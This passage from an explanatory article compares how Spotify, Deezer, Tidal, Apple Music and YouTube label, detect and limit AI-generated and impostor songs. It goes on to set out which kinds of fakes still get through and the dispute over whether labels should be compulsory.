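On 16 April 2026, Spotify began testing AI Credits, which show where musicians used AI in a song, for example in the vocals, lyrics or production. Artists disclose their AI use through their label or distributor, and listeners can see it listed in the song's credits on the mobile app. Spotify reports tens of thousands of AI credits a day. The number of songs is probably lower, since one song can have several credits.

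AI Credits are voluntary, and some distributors don't offer them. Spotify acknowledges that a song without an AI credit may still contain AI. An impostor has no reason to disclose anything, so the credits will do little about fakes in any of the four placements.

Verified by Spotify, also introduced in 2026, puts a checkmark on profiles that belong to real people who present themselves authentically. Spotify says that the verified profiles, which number in the hundreds of thousands, represent more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. The checkmark can help a fan tell Styles's page from an imitation. But it could make a fake song on his own page more convincing, because fans may assume that every song there is genuine. The fake Lathe of Heaven single appeared on a verified page.

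Spotify's AI Persona badges mark profiles whose performer doesn't seem to be a real person. Spotify announced the badges on 11 August 2026, let artists label themselves from that day, and started showing them in mid-September. In *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, Carman (2026) gave the example of the Velvet Sundown, an invented band whose creators had circulated AI-generated photos of its members.

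Besides relying on disclosure, Spotify has staff review profiles that seem to show photorealistic AI-generated people, starting with those that have larger audiences. Artists can appeal against a badge. Spotify recommends an AI Persona's music only to listeners who follow that persona.

The badge describes the identity on the profile, not how someone made the music, so it doesn't address a fake song on Beyoncé's own page, where the person in the photo is real. It could limit the reach of a cloned voice released under an invented name if the uploader also invented a realistic face. An uploader who used a cartoon or a logo might avoid the badge.

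### Deezer and Tidal

Since June 2025, Deezer has used software to find and tag fully AI-generated tracks, according to Music In Africa, so it doesn't depend on uploaders to disclose AI use or on artists to complain. It leaves tagged tracks out of editorial playlists and algorithmic recommendations, and no longer stores high-resolution copies of them. Listeners can also hide AI songs completely.

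Deezer's tags can appear in all four placements because the software analyzes the sound and doesn't use the names. A fan who finds an unexpected Beyoncé single with an AI tag has good reason to be suspicious. But the tag can't show whether she approved the song, and it may be missing if only the voice is artificial.

Deezer's refusal to pay for fraudulent plays makes bots less profitable, but it doesn't reduce what an impostor earns from real fans.

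Tidal has a stricter policy, according to Houghton. It uses detection software and pays nothing for tracks that are 100% AI-generated. An impostor who put a fully AI-generated album on Emily Portman's page could therefore earn nothing from it, even if every listener was a fan. But the policy also denies royalties to people who release AI music under their own names, and an impostor could try to avoid the rule by recording some of the parts.

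### Apple Music and YouTube

Apple Music introduced Transparency Tags in March 2026. Apple relies on labels and distributors to disclose AI use, Music In Africa reported, so the tags have the same weakness as Spotify's credits. Qobuz, another French streaming service, had started detecting and tagging AI music itself a month earlier.

Houghton says Apple Music and Amazon Music are much stricter and require legal proof of consent for the training data before they add a track to their catalogues. The Udio song "Riding High" appeared on both services, so if they do require this, they don't enforce it reliably.

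YouTube Music began labelling songs "primarily" created by AI on 14 October 2026. A song would qualify if AI had produced both the composition and the vocals, according to McNeal's *Hate AI songs?* (2026). Tapping the label opens a panel that explains how the artist used AI. YouTube was also developing a filter to hide these songs, according to ROMBO Magazine's *YouTube Starts Labelling AI-Generated Music, With a Listener Filter Still to Come* (2026).

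YouTube plans to extend the labels to its main app, where they may be more useful against fakes because users can upload songs directly.

YouTube has also worked on identifying cloned voices. In November 2023 it said its music partners would be able to request the removal of AI songs that mimic an artist's distinctive singing or rapping voice. In September 2024 it announced technology that would search for such imitations automatically within Content ID, the system rights holders use to find copies of their work on YouTube. It planned to test the technology with partners in early 2025. If the technology works well enough on finished songs, it comes closer than any AI label to addressing voice clones released under an unrelated name.

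### Which fakes still get through

| Placement | What can block or remove it | What can only warn listeners or limit its reach | What is most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The artist's own profile | Artist Profile Protection, mismatch reports | AI labels | Fakes on profiles that nobody manages |
| A false guest credit | Artist Profile Protection, for the credit but not the song | AI labels | The same song without the credit |
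| The artist's name in the title | Spotify's voice policy, if the song clones the voice | The spam filter, AI labels, AI Persona badges | Poor imitations that don't clone the voice |
| An unrelated name, with only the voice imitated | Spotify's voice policy after a complaint, YouTube's voice matching | AI labels, AI Persona badges | Clones that nobody recognises or reports |

Spotify now defends artists' profiles well, at least when the artists use Block. Other services could offer something similar. Houghton reports that Spotify calls itself the only streaming service to give artists this much control over the music under their names.

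Titles are harder to protect because Artist Profile Protection checks the artists listed on a release, not the titles. Before Tyler, the Creator released the album *Don't Tap the Glass* in 2025, AI tracks with imitations of its titles flooded Spotify and TikTok, according to Music Business Worldwide. One fake briefly held the number two spot under the album's name on Spotify. The spam filter might catch the worst cases, because Spotify counts tricks to rank higher in searches as spam. A label could also give services the titles of a forthcoming album so their staff could check any new song that used one.

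A near-copy of an artist's name can cause similar confusion. After the Australian band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard took its music off Spotify in 2025, an AI copycat called "King Lizard Wizard" appeared there with songs that used the band's titles and lyrics. To catch it, Spotify would have needed to look for similar names as well as identical ones. Fans searching for the band were also easier to mislead than usual because the real songs were no longer there.

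A fake released under an unrelated name is hardest to spot when the cloned singer isn't famous. Millions of people would recognise Freddie Mercury's voice, but a clone of Portman's could stay online for years without reaching anyone who knows her singing. It would probably earn very little, though.

### The dispute over labels

In London, Kooker called for common labelling standards, and the IFPI called for compulsory labels. A song could now have an automatic tag on Deezer, a voluntary credit on Spotify and no label elsewhere. Common standards would reduce this confusion and, in Kooker's view, help services enforce their rules. The argument for compulsory labels is that uploaders who want to deceive listeners won't label their songs voluntarily.

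Listeners seem to like the idea of labeling AI music. Music In Africa reports that 80% supported clear labels for fully AI-generated music in research that Deezer cites. Deezer has a commercial interest in this result, but it is plausible, since a label has no downside for listeners.

Spotify is also helping to develop a common standard for music credits through DDEX, an industry body that sets data formats, together with distributors such as DistroKid and CD Baby. It objects to classifying every song as either AI or not AI, because it sees AI use as "a spectrum, not a binary". One musician might write and perform a song and use AI only for a string part, while another generates everything from a one-sentence prompt. Giving both songs the same label would mislead people about the first.

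TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) reported that Sam Duboff, who directs Spotify's artist marketing and policy, also thinks it is hard to define what counts as AI music. Spotify has promised that disclosing AI use won't lower a song's ranking. This gives musicians less reason to hide their AI use, which matters because the disclosure system relies on their honesty.

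Spotify's argument is stronger against a single AI label for all music than against labelling the clear cases. Deezer tags only fully AI-generated tracks, and YouTube labels only songs that are primarily AI. Neither has to label a song just because a human singer used an AI string part, although people will still argue about what counts as "primarily" AI.

Spotify already uses a label of this kind for AI Personas because it says it can clearly determine whether a profile represents a real person. Uploaders who disclose an AI Persona also lose recommendations, which gives them some reason not to disclose it, but Spotify's reviews are supposed to catch those who don't. Spotify could combine disclosure and checking in the same way for fully AI-generated songs.

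Even if labels were compulsory, services would still have to check them, because impostors would lie about using AI. If a law fined services only for missing labels, services would have a reason to label doubtful songs as AI. This would hurt human musicians with unusual recordings.

Neither side's proposal would show whether an imitated artist had agreed. To fix this, the credits could name any singer whose voice the AI imitates, and services could ask that singer's label to confirm permission. Impostors would leave this field blank, but if software matched the voice to Beyoncé's and found no confirmed permission, a reviewer would have a much better reason to hold the song than an AI tag alone provides.

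### Licensed AI remixes

Some companies hope to give fans an authorised alternative. Spotify has developed an AI remix tool with Universal, and by 20 October 2026 artists who release music through Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore could opt in, according to Hypebot.

Sony doesn't appear to have joined the remix tool, but it has made related agreements besides its licence to Klay. In October 2025 Spotify announced that it would develop AI products with Sony, Universal, Warner, Believe and Merlin, which represents independent labels. They agreed that artists should be able to choose whether to take part and should be paid if they do.

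No public evidence shows that licensed versions reduce demand for fakes. They could plausibly attract fans who make voice clones for fun and would happily use a legal tool. They are less likely to deter impostors who want royalties, or to draw away fans who play a fake Styles single by mistake, since those fans weren't looking for an AI remix.

Sony's requests sped up in 2026 while companies were developing these tools, but that doesn't show that licensing fails, because the tools may not have included Sony's artists. Universal could better test whether licensing works by comparing the number of fakes of its participating artists, before and after they joined, with the number for equally popular artists who stayed out.
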